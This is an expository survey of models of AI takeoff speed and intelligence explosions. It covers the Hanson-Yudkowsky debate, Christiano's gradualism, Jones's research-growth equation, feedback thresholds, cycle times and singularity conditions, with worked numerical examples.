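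Yudkowsky's other objection borrows from the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that an observed relationship between inflation and unemployment could break down when the central bank changed its policy, because people would change their expectations. Similarly, past growth came from human brains of roughly constant design, so the trend might not hold if that design changed. This is a good reason to distrust Hanson's figures, though it does not provide better ones.

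The harder problem for Yudkowsky was explaining why the most advanced country doesn't pull further ahead every year, as it should if knowledge builds on itself. His answer was that countries can learn from each other. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3 percent, because China could easily import what others had already learned. Humans kept pulling away from chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not import human genes.

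Whether AIs develop like countries or like species depends on how easily one system can use what another has learned. If AIs are similar enough to trade code and skills, each gets most of its improvements from the others, as Hanson expected. If their designs are incompatible and their owners keep secrets, one AI can get far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky thought the second outcome more likely, mainly because he expected very large returns. In his deliberately extreme example, a trick produces superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it, so no rival has time to find it too. His conclusion follows, but the example assumes the large return that Hanson doubted.

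### Why the return is a curve

Yudkowsky describes the 2013 report as a shorter and, he hopes, more coherent successor to the debate. The report concerns the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much more thinking ability a system gains by using its existing ability to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. He sketches three possibilities.

In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below one. Suppose an AI spends 1,000 units of work on improving itself and gains the natural logarithm of that amount, about 6.91 units. Reinvesting those units raises the gain to only 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above one, and AI becomes part of an economy that grows exponentially at a gradually rising rate. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above one, and the system can reinvest quickly, without waiting for new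 factories.

Yudkowsky argues that the return varies with what a system invests in and what it already has, although these labels suggest that k has a single value that research might one day reveal. A million-dollar innovation that makes every process 1 percent better is a terrible purchase for a company worth ten million dollars but an excellent one for a company worth a billion. Similarly, a better algorithm is worth more to an AI with more hardware, so adding computers could push k from below one to above one.

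The delay before reinvestment matters as well. An investment that multiplies resources by 1.001 in an hour can outperform one that multiplies them by 100 in a year. If the hourly gain can be repeated and reinvested all year, it multiplies resources by about 6,300.

Yudkowsky also distinguishes between running more minds, running faster or larger ones, and designing better ones. He expects more minds to yield the least and better designs the most. Hanson's model of copied human brains included only the number of minds, which Yudkowsky thought biased its growth estimates downwards. Hanson replied that one can leave a factor out of a model without thinking it negligible.

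### Hominid evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence for large returns is the evolution of the human brain. By his dates, our ancestors took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and another 1.8 million to become *Homo sapiens*. If each step up in intelligence had required ten times as much evolutionary work as the last, the second interval should have been much longer than the first. Natural selection is also slow. A mutation that raises fitness by 3 percent needs about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Yudkowsky reasons that if such a crude process could keep improving brains, a system that used each improvement to search for the next should accelerate.

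Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but most of the difference in ability probably comes from better organisation, so he does not use the size difference to measure how much extra hardware adds to ability. He argues instead from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 percent of the body's total. If extra thinking had been worth little, a more efficient brain would have evolved to be smaller and do the same work with less energy. Because brains grew instead, he infers that better organisation must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

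Equal stretches of time may not represent equal selection pressure on the brain. Competition among early humans probably came to depend more on intelligence, so the pressure may have been stronger in the later period. Yudkowsky accepts this and concludes that returns may have been steady, even though the fossils seem to show them rising. He doubts that they fell sharply, because mutations with very small benefits rarely spread.

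A more serious difficulty is that human achievements also depend on culture. No human could have reached the Moon without language, writing and millions of other people. If much of the human advantage over chimpanzees came from being able to accumulate knowledge, it may have been a one-time gain. Yudkowsky replies that humans are a young species and unlikely to have passed every such threshold. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how much the next threshold would add. An AI that learns from human writing also already has part of the advantage that separated humans from chimpanzees.

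### Moore's law

Yudkowsky's example about computer chips resembles Chalmers's speed explosion. If engineers who double the speed of computers every 18 months ran on those computers themselves, each doubling would take half as long as the last, and all the doublings together would take 36 months. He uses the example to argue that a trend produced by human researchers should bend upwards when the researchers speed up, and does not offer it as a forecast.

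Kurzweil once suggested to Yudkowsky that the difficulty of improving chips might rise as fast as researchers' abilities, which would preserve the old trend. Thorstad's semiconductor figures suggest that difficulty rises much more slowly, by about 14 percent per doubling if chips doubled every two years. Adding that increase to Yudkowsky's example makes each doubling take 57 percent as long as the one before, and the whole series takes 42 months instead of 36.

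A more damaging objection is that the example assumes everything speeds up along with the chips. Companies would still have to build factories and run physical experiments, and thinking faster does little to help a researcher who is waiting for equipment. Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously and no longer expects Moore's law to matter much. He thinks a self-improving AI would first improve its algorithms and use existing computers.

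### Chess programs

Chess provides evidence for both sides. Giving a fixed program exponentially more computing power raises its rating only linearly, the pattern behind Felten's scepticism. But better software also raised ratings. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700. Yudkowsky compares it with a later program, Deep Rybka 3, which reached 3,202 on about a fifth of the computing power. A player rated 500 points higher should win about 95 percent of the game points.

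Yudkowsky thinks this shows that better algorithms can add a lot even when hardware gives diminishing returns. But people wrote those algorithms, and progress sped up after they began to publish their code. He concedes that this supports Hanson's picture of shared innovation, and says it helped persuade him that a broad, economy-wide takeoff was "not completely unthinkable".

Yudkowsky also cites a 1999 chess game in which Kasparov played an online team that chose its moves by vote, typically with about 5,000 people voting on each move. Kasparov won, which Yudkowsky takes as a sign that human minds combine inefficiently. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during the game, and added a note that this substantially weakens the evidence.

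### Christiano and the gradual takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in 2011, and their book includes a transcript. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the AI researcher Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side with his 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds". Hanson's focus on emulated brains had come to look less relevant because machine learning had advanced much faster than brain uploading.

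Christiano argued, without relying on emulations, that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse at it, and before that a mediocre one. These earlier systems would speed up research and the economy, so the extremely good one would arrive in a world already changing fast. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. "Slow" is relative here, since doubling in four years means growing about 19 percent a year.

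He also interpreted human evolution differently. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build technology, so their failure at both is weak evidence of what a mind slightly weaker than a human's could do if someone were trying to make it useful, as AI developers do with every version. This weakens the inference from a sudden jump in evolution to a sudden jump in AI, but it does not rule out a missing ingredient that turns a mediocre researcher into an excellent one.

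It also isn't always clear what counts as gradual progress. DeepMind's Go programs may have improved smoothly on the company's internal ratings, but the same progress looked like a leap to outsiders who had followed computer Go for decades. Someone who can choose the measure and the period after the fact can usually make progress look fairly steady.

### Which claims could fail

Hanson's doubling times and Christiano's definition are precise enough to test, but only once a takeoff begins, because ordinary economic growth before then is compatible with both.

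Yudkowsky's claim that systems either stall or explode is harder to test. In the 2013 version, he applies it to a system improving itself without outside help. AI companies with human researchers do not meet that condition, so years of steady progress there would not refute his claim.

Yudkowsky's sketch of an explosion was more open to challenge. In his scenario, an AI first improves itself and then becomes able to predict protein structures, which soon leads to molecular factories and much faster computers. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted many protein structures with high accuracy without first going through a run of self-improvement, and no molecular factories followed. Yudkowsky could answer that he had imagined a superintelligence that would know how to use the predictions. Even so, protein structure prediction turned out to be a poor indicator of how far self-improvement had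 gone.

Yudkowsky recognised that the debate needed claims that were easier to falsify. He proposed that each side write down curves relating investment to output and identify those that historical evidence had already ruled out. Researchers could then put the remaining curves into a common model and estimate how likely each was. He expected early attempts to yield mostly "Dunno," and a good model to yield a few yes-or-no answers.

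## Growth models and the threshold for acceleration

Economists already had a candidate for the common model that Yudkowsky asked for. *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) proposed a relation between research effort and technological progress, and several recent models of AI self-improvement start from it.

### Jones's equation

Jones was responding to models in which doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of technological growth. He argued that the record of industrialised countries did not fit this prediction. The central equation of his modified model is

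dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets how productive they are.

The exponent λ, which is at most one, accounts for duplicated effort. Researchers working at the same time pursue the same ideas and have to coordinate, so twice as many of them may produce less than twice the progress. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by only about 1.41.

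The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find, or "fishing out". Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ / A^β

If β is 0.8 and the number of researchers stays the same, every doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 43 percent. The growth rate never reaches zero, so diminishing returns of this form can't halt progress on their own, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes.

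Technology can grow at a constant percentage rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing. L^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so technology (A) grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers (L). This ratio is r, the returns to research. If r is 1.25 and the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by about 5 percent a year. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) emphasises that long-run growth depends on this ratio rather than on λ or β individually.

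Eth and Davidson define r for AI software as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. They give several reasons to expect r to be roughly constant, including that researchers find the easier ideas first and that each idea tends to improve software by some percentage. Manufacturing has a similar pattern, in which a product's cost falls by a steady percentage each time its cumulative production doubles, and this has held for decades for transistors and solar panels. But that pattern concerns production rather than research, and Eth and Davidson say that choosing the wrong formula is one of the mistakes that could overturn their whole analysis.

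### When AI supplies the labour

Jones's equation takes the number of researchers as given. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) raises the possibility that AI could help or even replace researchers, which would make L depend on A.

The simplest version of the loop assumes that AI can already do every research task as well as a person. A is then the efficiency of the software, meaning how many AI researchers a given amount of computing power can run. If C is the computing power available for research, the workforce is

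L = C · A

A data centre that runs 10,000 AI researchers today could run 20,000 after a doubling of efficiency, without a single new chip. Substituting this workforce into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and the proportional growth rate becomes

growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of efficiency now has two effects on the growth rate. The larger workforce multiplies it by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of further progress divides it by 2^β. With computing power fixed, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above one. It stays constant if they are equal, and falls if β is greater.

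The amount of computing power does not affect this threshold. If λ is one, a company with twice as many chips as its rival improves its software twice as fast at any given level of efficiency, but its progress accelerates only if the rival's would too.

The letter r has two meanings in this literature. It can mean the ratio λ/β, but in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both are above one exactly when λ exceeds β, so the threshold is the same. But with λ at 1 and β at 0.8, the ratio is 1.25, while Ord's r is 1.2. From here on, r means the ratio.

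In this equation, any r above one leads to a finite-time singularity, but that result depends on writing the feedback as a power of A. Ord's counterexample is growth proportional to A · log A, where the growth rate keeps rising but A is finite on every date. He thinks this formula could apply if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of AI researchers grew, in proportion to the logarithm of that number. He also warns that either stepping on toes or fishing out could easily prevent this.

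### Two worked cases

Suppose that AI researchers don't duplicate one another's work, so λ is one, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Effort is the number of AI researchers multiplied by the time they spend, scaled so that the first doubling takes 100 units. The table shows four doublings for two systems that differ only in β.

| Doubling of efficiency | Effort, β = 0.8 | Months, β = 0.8 | Effort, β = 1.25 | Months, β = 1.25 |
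| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 100 | 12.0 | 100 | 12.0 |
| Second | 174 | 10.4 | 238 | 14.3 |
| Third | 303 | 9.1 | 566 | 17.0 |
| Fourth | 528 | 7.9 | 1,345 | 20.2 |

When λ is one, each doubling needs 2^β times the effort of the last. If β is 0.8, so that the returns to research are 1.25, each doubling needs 1.74 times the effort. Because the workforce has also doubled, it takes 1.74/2, or 0.87, times as long. If β is 1.25, so that the returns are 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times the effort and takes 1.19 times as long.

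Research gets harder in both systems. Each time efficiency doubles, an hour of AI work produces 43 percent less of a doubling in the accelerating system and 58 percent less in the slowing one. Progress can accelerate even when each unit of effort yields a smaller percentage gain than before, as long as the supply of effort grows faster than the effort needed. In the accelerating system, the supply doubles while the effort needed rises by 74 percent.

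The two systems would be hard to tell apart at first. After two years, the first is about 4.5 times as efficient as at the start and the second about 3.6 times. After five years, they are about 183 and 14 times as efficient. If nothing interrupted the first system, its doublings would shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years. The second system would never stop improving, but after ten years it would be only about 70 times as efficient as at the start.

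Eth and Davidson make the same point with an imaginary research field that measures progress in papers. One AI researcher starts out writing one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. Each later doubling takes more papers than the last, but the researcher also writes them faster. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second lasts a month and a half, and the whole infinite series of doublings ends after eight months.

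Software can improve a great deal even as its growth rate falls. Eth and Davidson consider software whose first doubling after full automation takes one month, with r at 0.7. Each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, yet the software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. They think this is roughly comparable to recent annual progress from software and hardware together, but it would start from systems that could already do AI research on their own. The danger depends on how fast progress is at the start as well as on whether r is above one, which determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

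Duplicated effort also changes the pace. Halving both exponents in the accelerating system, to λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, leaves r at 1.25. But each doubling now takes 0.93 times as long as the last, compared with 0.87 before, because the growth rate depends on the difference between λ and β, which has also halved. Eth and Davidson left duplication out of their graph of possible trajectories and acknowledge that including it would bring both the fast and the slow curves closer to an exponential. They expect AI systems doing research to duplicate less work than human researchers do, since copies of an AI could share databases and start from the same plan.

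Eth and Davidson also discuss whether growth could stay on the boundary, with r equal to one. This would be very unlikely to happen by coincidence, but people might keep the growth rate steady by imposing restrictions when progress felt too fast and removing them when it felt too slow. Eth and Davidson compare this to the pandemic, when many countries kept the number of people each patient infected near one by tightening and loosening lockdowns.

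### What "no diminishing returns" means

In 2018 a theoretical computer scientist posted a toy model online that seemed to make an intelligence explosion much less likely. In the model, a system does research at a speed equal to its intelligence, which depends on how much research has accumulated. If intelligence is proportional to accumulated research, it grows exponentially. If it is proportional to the square root of accumulated research, it grows linearly. If it is proportional to the logarithm, it is still below 17 after a million time steps. The post concluded that an exponential explosion requires AI design to be one of the rare tasks without diminishing returns, which seemed contrary to experience.

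The mathematics matches Jones's equation. When nobody duplicates work, efficiency eventually grows in proportion to accumulated research raised to the power r. The toy model's proportional case therefore corresponds to r = 1, and its square-root case to r = 0.5. According to a postscript, any power above one would produce a singularity.

One commenter objected to describing the proportional case as having no diminishing returns. In the proportional case, doubling the accumulated research doubles intelligence, so each doubling takes twice as much new research as the last. The commenter thought it nearly as natural to start by assuming that a fixed amount of research always doubles efficiency, because clever tricks more often make a system 10 percent better than add a fixed number of points to it. Compared with this alternative (β = 0), the proportional case already has strongly diminishing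 returns, and progress can accelerate even while each percentage gain gets harder to find.

The author agreed that proportional returns were more plausible if breakthroughs multiply what a system can do, and admitted he or she hadn't thought of this. The commenter had also pointed out that chips improved faster than investment in chip research grew, which implies an r above one for semiconductors. The value of r for AI software has to come from data on past research, but the exchange removes a reason for assuming in advance that it must be below one.

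The same ambiguity affects the two worked cases. Suppose efficiency starts at 1 in the accelerating system. The first doubling adds one unit for 100 units of effort and the second adds two units for 174, so the effort per added unit falls from 100 to 87. In the slowing system, it rises from 100 to 119. Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed per added unit, so the accelerating system gets easier to improve by his measure, even though it gets harder by the percentage measure. In this model the workforce is proportional to A, so units gained per hour of AI work rise whenever the growth rate rises. The claim that acceleration is compatible with falling gains per unit of effort therefore applies to percentage gains.

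### Adding up the feedback paths

The condition λ > β assumes that a one percent gain in efficiency always yields one percent more research labour. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with a more general rule. They draw each model as a network of variables, with an arrow wherever one variable influences another, and label each arrow with an elasticity. The strength of a path is the product of its elasticities. The total elasticity is the sum of the strengths of all paths from the level of efficiency to the arrival of new improvements, and progress accelerates when it exceeds one.

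In Jones's equation, past discoveries affect the next ones only directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β, which is 0.2 when β is 0.8. AI research adds an indirect path, in which better efficiency raises AI capabilities and better capabilities speed up research. If a one percent gain in efficiency speeds up research by one percent through this path, the total elasticity is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 and progress accelerates. If it speeds up research by only 0.7 percent, perhaps because people still do part of the work, the total is 0.9 and progress slows down. Research is equally difficult in both cases, with r at 1.25.

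Cunningham and colleagues also rearrange the rule into a product that is easier to compare with data. The return to research, r, multiplied by the percentage increase in research effort from a one percent gain in efficiency, must be above one. If r is 1.25, that increase must exceed 0.8 percent. An r only slightly above one is enough only if efficiency gains pass through to research almost completely, while a higher r can compensate for some incomplete pass-through.

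This is why they estimate that a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index must make research at least 15 percent more productive. They take the return to research to be about one, and they infer from scaling studies that a one percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. If a rise of 0.065 points is to make research one percent more productive, a full point must make it about 15 percent more productive.

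The elasticities can change as a system improves, so a total above one today does not guarantee acceleration next year. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" in which AI improves only some of the algorithms that training depends on. Suppose two procedures each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only the second. Even if the second procedure no longer needed any computing power, overall efficiency would only double. Gains are also limited when an algorithm has little room to improve. Code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast, however good the AI that rewrites it.

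A single sum is also not enough when several technologies improve one another. Suppose that a one percent improvement in software raises the pace of software improvement by 0.8 percent and the pace of chip improvement by 0.3 percent, and that a one percent improvement in chips raises the pace of chip improvement by 0.8 percent and of software improvement by 0.3 percent. Neither technology could accelerate while the other stood still. But if both improve by one percent, the pace of improvement in each rises by 1.1 percent, so they accelerate together. In larger networks, progress accelerates when the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of these elasticities is above one. In this example it is 1.1.

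Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) developed this general version in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* It includes feedback between fields of research and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if all the loops together overcome diminishing returns, so the economic loop lowers the return that research needs on its own. Erdil and colleagues show this in a simple economy that reinvests its output in equipment and research. If one percent more equipment raises that economy's output by 0.3 percent, growth becomes explosive when r is above 0.7.

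Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* applies the reasoning to three loops, through software, chip technology and chip production. It gives software about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, chip technology about 65 percent and chip production about 80 percent. These figures are subjective estimates. A software loop that falls short of the threshold could still help the others pass it.

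### Efficiency and intelligence

Good and Chalmers wrote about machines becoming more intelligent, whereas in the model with L = C · A, machines come to need less computing power for the same work. A has to measure efficiency because the workforce L is computing power C multiplied by A, which only makes sense if doubling A doubles the number of researchers. No intelligence scale has this property. For example, a score of 200 on a test does not mean that a system can do the work of two systems that score 100.

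Efficiency is also easier to measure. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of capability. In their example, better algorithms had made it 700 times faster by 2026 to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Similarly, Erdil and colleagues measure progress in the chess program Stockfish by how much less computing power a newer version needs to play as well as an older one. This avoids Felten's question about whether Elo ratings are the natural scale.

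The size of an AI workforce depends on the cost of running a system, but many of the available figures are for the cost of training one. Eth and Davidson expect the two costs to fall at similar rates. In OpenAI's data on image recognition, training efficiency doubled about every 16 months and running efficiency about every 15.

Ord concludes that the model describes an efficiency explosion, more precisely a labour explosion, and does not model the actual intelligence explosion. He suggests that it gives something like a lower bound, since an AI company could also use its researchers to make the systems smarter and would presumably choose the best mix. That is reasonable once AI can do all of the research, but it is less reassuring to someone who doubts that AI will reach that point, because the equation assumes it already has.

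Eth and Davidson include gains in intelligence by converting them into the same unit. If a smarter system speeds up research as much as running twice as many copies of the old one would, they count the improvement as a doubling of software. This definition works, but it assumes that some number of extra copies would speed up research as much as the smarter system does.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) rejects the assumption that only the total amount of research labour matters. If it were true, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a unit of computing power does on those tasks.

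Acceleration then requires two conditions:

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

Here η is the percentage gain in efficiency from a one percent improvement in AI technology, and μ is the percentage by which the same improvement shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The parameter σ, between zero and one, measures how far extra work on some tasks can make up for too little work on others. If η is one, the first condition is the familiar requirement that r be above one.

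The second condition, which is new, is that each doubling of AI technology must remove a large enough share of the remaining human-only tasks. With λ at 1, β at 0.8 and σ at Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, that share must exceed about 19 percent. If σ is close to zero, so that the slowest tasks limit overall progress, it must exceed about 43 percent. Acceleration doesn't require AI to take over every task, as long as the human share keeps shrinking quickly enough.

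Neither kind of progress can replace the other. If AI systems only become cheaper, research has to wait for the people who do the remaining tasks. If they only learn new tasks, the same computing power is spread over more of the work, and the number of automated researchers does not grow. Tadepalli still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a single task, so an AI that does the task brilliantly counts the same as one that does it adequately at a lower cost. The objection about the students and Radford therefore applies to each task, although Tadepalli considers the assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole.

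The capabilities that speed up AI research may also differ from those that matter elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which contribute to the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities appear in the condition for accelerating efficiency. If broad capabilities depend on data that better algorithms cannot supply, algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while AI's usefulness in most jobs did not.

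## Cycle length, and whether shrinking gains can still be explosive

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, as though every small gain in efficiency immediately sped up research. Real improvements arrive in steps, since a better training method helps only after the next model has finished training. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares this with a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, which are short enough for a continuous equation to describe the feedback well. Steps in AI development can last months or years, so a mathematical model of them has to include the length of each cycle as well as its gain.

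### Two sums

Suppose the first cycle multiplies capability by 1 + g₁, the second by 1 + g₂, and so on. Taking logarithms turns this chain of multiplications into a sum:

log Aₙ = log A₀ + log(1 + g₁) + log(1 + g₂) + … + log(1 + gₙ)

Capability grows without limit only if the logarithms of the gain factors add up to infinity. For a small gain g, log(1 + g) is almost equal to g, so the percentage gains themselves must add up to infinity. They can do so even while shrinking towards zero.

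Whether capability becomes infinite by some date also depends on the cycle times T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. Infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period only if these times add up to a finite number. A finite-time singularity therefore needs both an infinite sum of logarithms and a finite sum of cycle times. Ord proves an equivalent theorem, stated in points added per cycle, and calls the requirement on cycle times the Zeno condition.

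Three example systems each have a first cycle that takes a year and improves the system by 10 percent. The first system repeats this every year, so it grows exponentially. The logarithms of its growth factors add up to infinity, so its growth has no limit, but its cycle times also add up to infinity, so reaching infinity would take forever.

The second system also gains 10 percent per cycle, but each cycle is 10 percent shorter than the last. The cycles take 1 year, 0.9 years, 0.81 years and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten years. After five years the difference is still small, with the second system 77 percent above its starting level and the first 61 percent above. The second system passes ten times its starting level after 9.3 years, and a thousand times its starting level less than two days before the end of year ten.

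In the third system, cycle n brings a gain of 10/n percent, as in the earlier series without a ceiling. The first cycle takes a year and each later cycle takes half as long as the one before, so the cycle times add up to two years. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … is infinite, because the third and fourth terms together exceed a half, as do the next four, the next eight and so on. So on paper, the system passes every finite level within two years.

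But capability after n cycles is only about 1.05 × n^0.1, so a tenfold gain takes about six billion cycles. The 56th cycle would have to last less than a nanosecond, when the system would be just 57 percent above its starting level. If no cycle could take less than a second, the tenfold gain would take about 190 years.

| Gain in cycle n | Cycle times | Cycles to a tenfold gain | Time to a tenfold gain | Singularity |
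| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | One year each | 25 | 25 years | None |
| 10% | Each 10% shorter | 25 | 9.3 years | At ten years |
| 10%/n | Each half as long | About 6 billion | Just under two years | At two years |
| 10%/n | Each half as long, but at least one second | About 6 billion | About 190 years | None |

Improvement is explosive if its proportional growth rate rises. For small gains, that rate is roughly the gain per cycle divided by the cycle time, so shrinking gains can still be explosive if the cycles shorten faster than the gains fall. The third system grows at about 10 percent a year during its first two cycles, 13 percent during the third and 20 percent during the fourth.

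A rising growth rate doesn't guarantee much total growth. Chalmers's halving gains can never add more than about 21 percent. If each cycle is a third as long as the one before, the growth rate rises by about half every cycle, but the whole infinite series ends after 18 months with the system about 21 percent better than it started.

### Faster than exponential without a singularity

The rising-percentage system with six-month cycles had no singularity, and neither does any system with a fixed cycle length, however fast its gains grow. Suppose each cycle adds the square of current capability. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², a system that starts at 1 becomes infinite after one unit of time. With one-year cycles, it grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, then passes three million in the fifth year. That is much faster than exponential growth, but capability is finite on every date. The same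 is true if the cycles get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

Continuous models can also grow this way. If dA/dt = f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If f(A) is always positive, there is a singularity only if this integral is finite. For f(A) = A², it equals 1/A₀. For Ord's counterexample, f(A) = A · log A, the time needed to reach a level A is log(log A) − log(log A₀), which grows without limit, though extremely slowly. The solution for any starting level above one is A(t) = A₀^(eᵗ), so the number of digits in A grows exponentially. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred this formula to ones with a singularity because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

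In continuous models, growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity is a narrow special case. If the growth rate is A · log A, for example, squaring the logarithm produces a singularity. In models with separate cycles, such growth is the default, because a singularity also requires the cycle times to fall towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. Cycle times of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 of a year and so on add up to about 1.6 years, while the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed a version of this in his own models, where a quadratic increase in machine speed was enough for a singularity and a linear one was not.

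A singularity in a model is a poor guide to how much progress to expect soon. Ord compares a system that multiplies A by 2^A in every cycle, with cycle times falling as 1/n, to one that adds 1/n to A in cycle n, with cycle times falling as 1/n^1.01. Only the second has a singularity, because only its cycle times have a finite sum. If both start at A = 1 and the first cycle takes a year, that singularity is about a century away. After four cycles, or a little over two years, A is a 620-digit number in the first system and 3.1 in the second.

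Measurements can't settle whether there will be a singularity either, because the conditions for one concern an infinite number of cycles or an infinite range of capability. Better or worse returns later can always reverse the result. For example, growth of 10, 20 and 30 percent in three successive months need not lead to a singularity, though it might look like the approach to one. Ord calculates that if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would follow e^(0.05t²), where t is in months, and would increase more than a thousandfold in the first year without ever reaching a singularity. Ord still counts an elasticity above one as some evidence for an explosion, and suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times as well.

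### How short a cycle can get

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. The fastest loops, in which an agent redesigns its own harness, improve only a small part of what makes AI research productive. Ord expects these loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. A loop that improves the model itself usually has to wait for training.

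Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, examines this delay after AI has fully automated AI research. It tentatively concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration but not prevent it. In Forethought's spreadsheet model, retraining makes an explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. Except with very extreme parameter values, the explosion takes more than ten months with the 100-day run and more than seven months with the 30-day run.

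The note's theoretical analysis, which gives smaller delays, assumes that training runs get shorter as the explosion approaches. That is possible, but a company with a more efficient training method can use it to get an equally good model sooner or a better model in the same time. The more it shortens its cycles, the less it gains from each one.

Adding researchers may not shorten a cycle by much. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. AI experiments likewise contain computations that must wait for earlier ones. With more chips, a company can run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or some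 other technical advance to finish any one of them sooner.

Standard growth models allow for duplicated work through the exponent λ, but they still imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell adds a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at once. This ceiling rises as the technology for dividing and coordinating work improves. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual threshold for r still applies. If it rises more slowly than the supply of effort but faster than the technology being improved, an explosion still happens, though it takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but can't make growth accelerate indefinitely.

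Trammell thinks the switch to automated researchers could raise the ceiling a great deal at once, because copies of an AI may be much easier to coordinate than people. How fast it would rise after that is unknown. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work.

A minimum cycle time changes the shape of growth, but growth can still be very fast. Suppose the second system in the table can't complete a cycle in less than a week. It reaches this limit after 38 cycles, near the end of year ten, and then gains 10 percent a week. Its growth is now only exponential, but still about 140-fold a year. Ord considers a similar sequence plausible for AI. Progress would begin as an exponential at the speed of human research, accelerate as AI shortened the cycles, settle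 into a much faster exponential and finally level off.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev calls his ratio of feedback to rising difficulty a reproduction number, the term epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects. It indicates whether a small extra improvement leads to a larger or smaller effect in later cycles:

R = χa / σ

He measures capability by how cheaply a system can complete a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, on a logarithmic scale. The recursive gain, a, is how strongly an increase in capability could raise the productivity of later research. The fraction χ is how much of that potential survives testing, training and deployment. The product aχ is the realized recursive gain. Finally, σ is the rate at which progress gets harder as capability rises.

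Suppose a 1 percent improvement could make later research 1.5 percent more productive, but only 80 percent of that gain gets through, so productivity rises by 1.2 percent. If the same improvement makes the next one 1 percent harder to find, R is 1.2 and the effect grows from cycle to cycle. If only half the gain gets through, R is 0.75 and the effect dies away. By raising the share that gets through, better testing could take a company past the threshold with no change in the underlying AI.

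When there is no delay and the quantities are constant, the condition that R exceed one has the same form as the threshold for r, with χa in place of λ and σ in place of β. Burtsev's main addition is the delay τ between an increase in capability and the resulting increase in research productivity. If v is the current speed of progress, the growth rate m of a small extra improvement satisfies

m = vσ(R · e^(−mτ) − 1)

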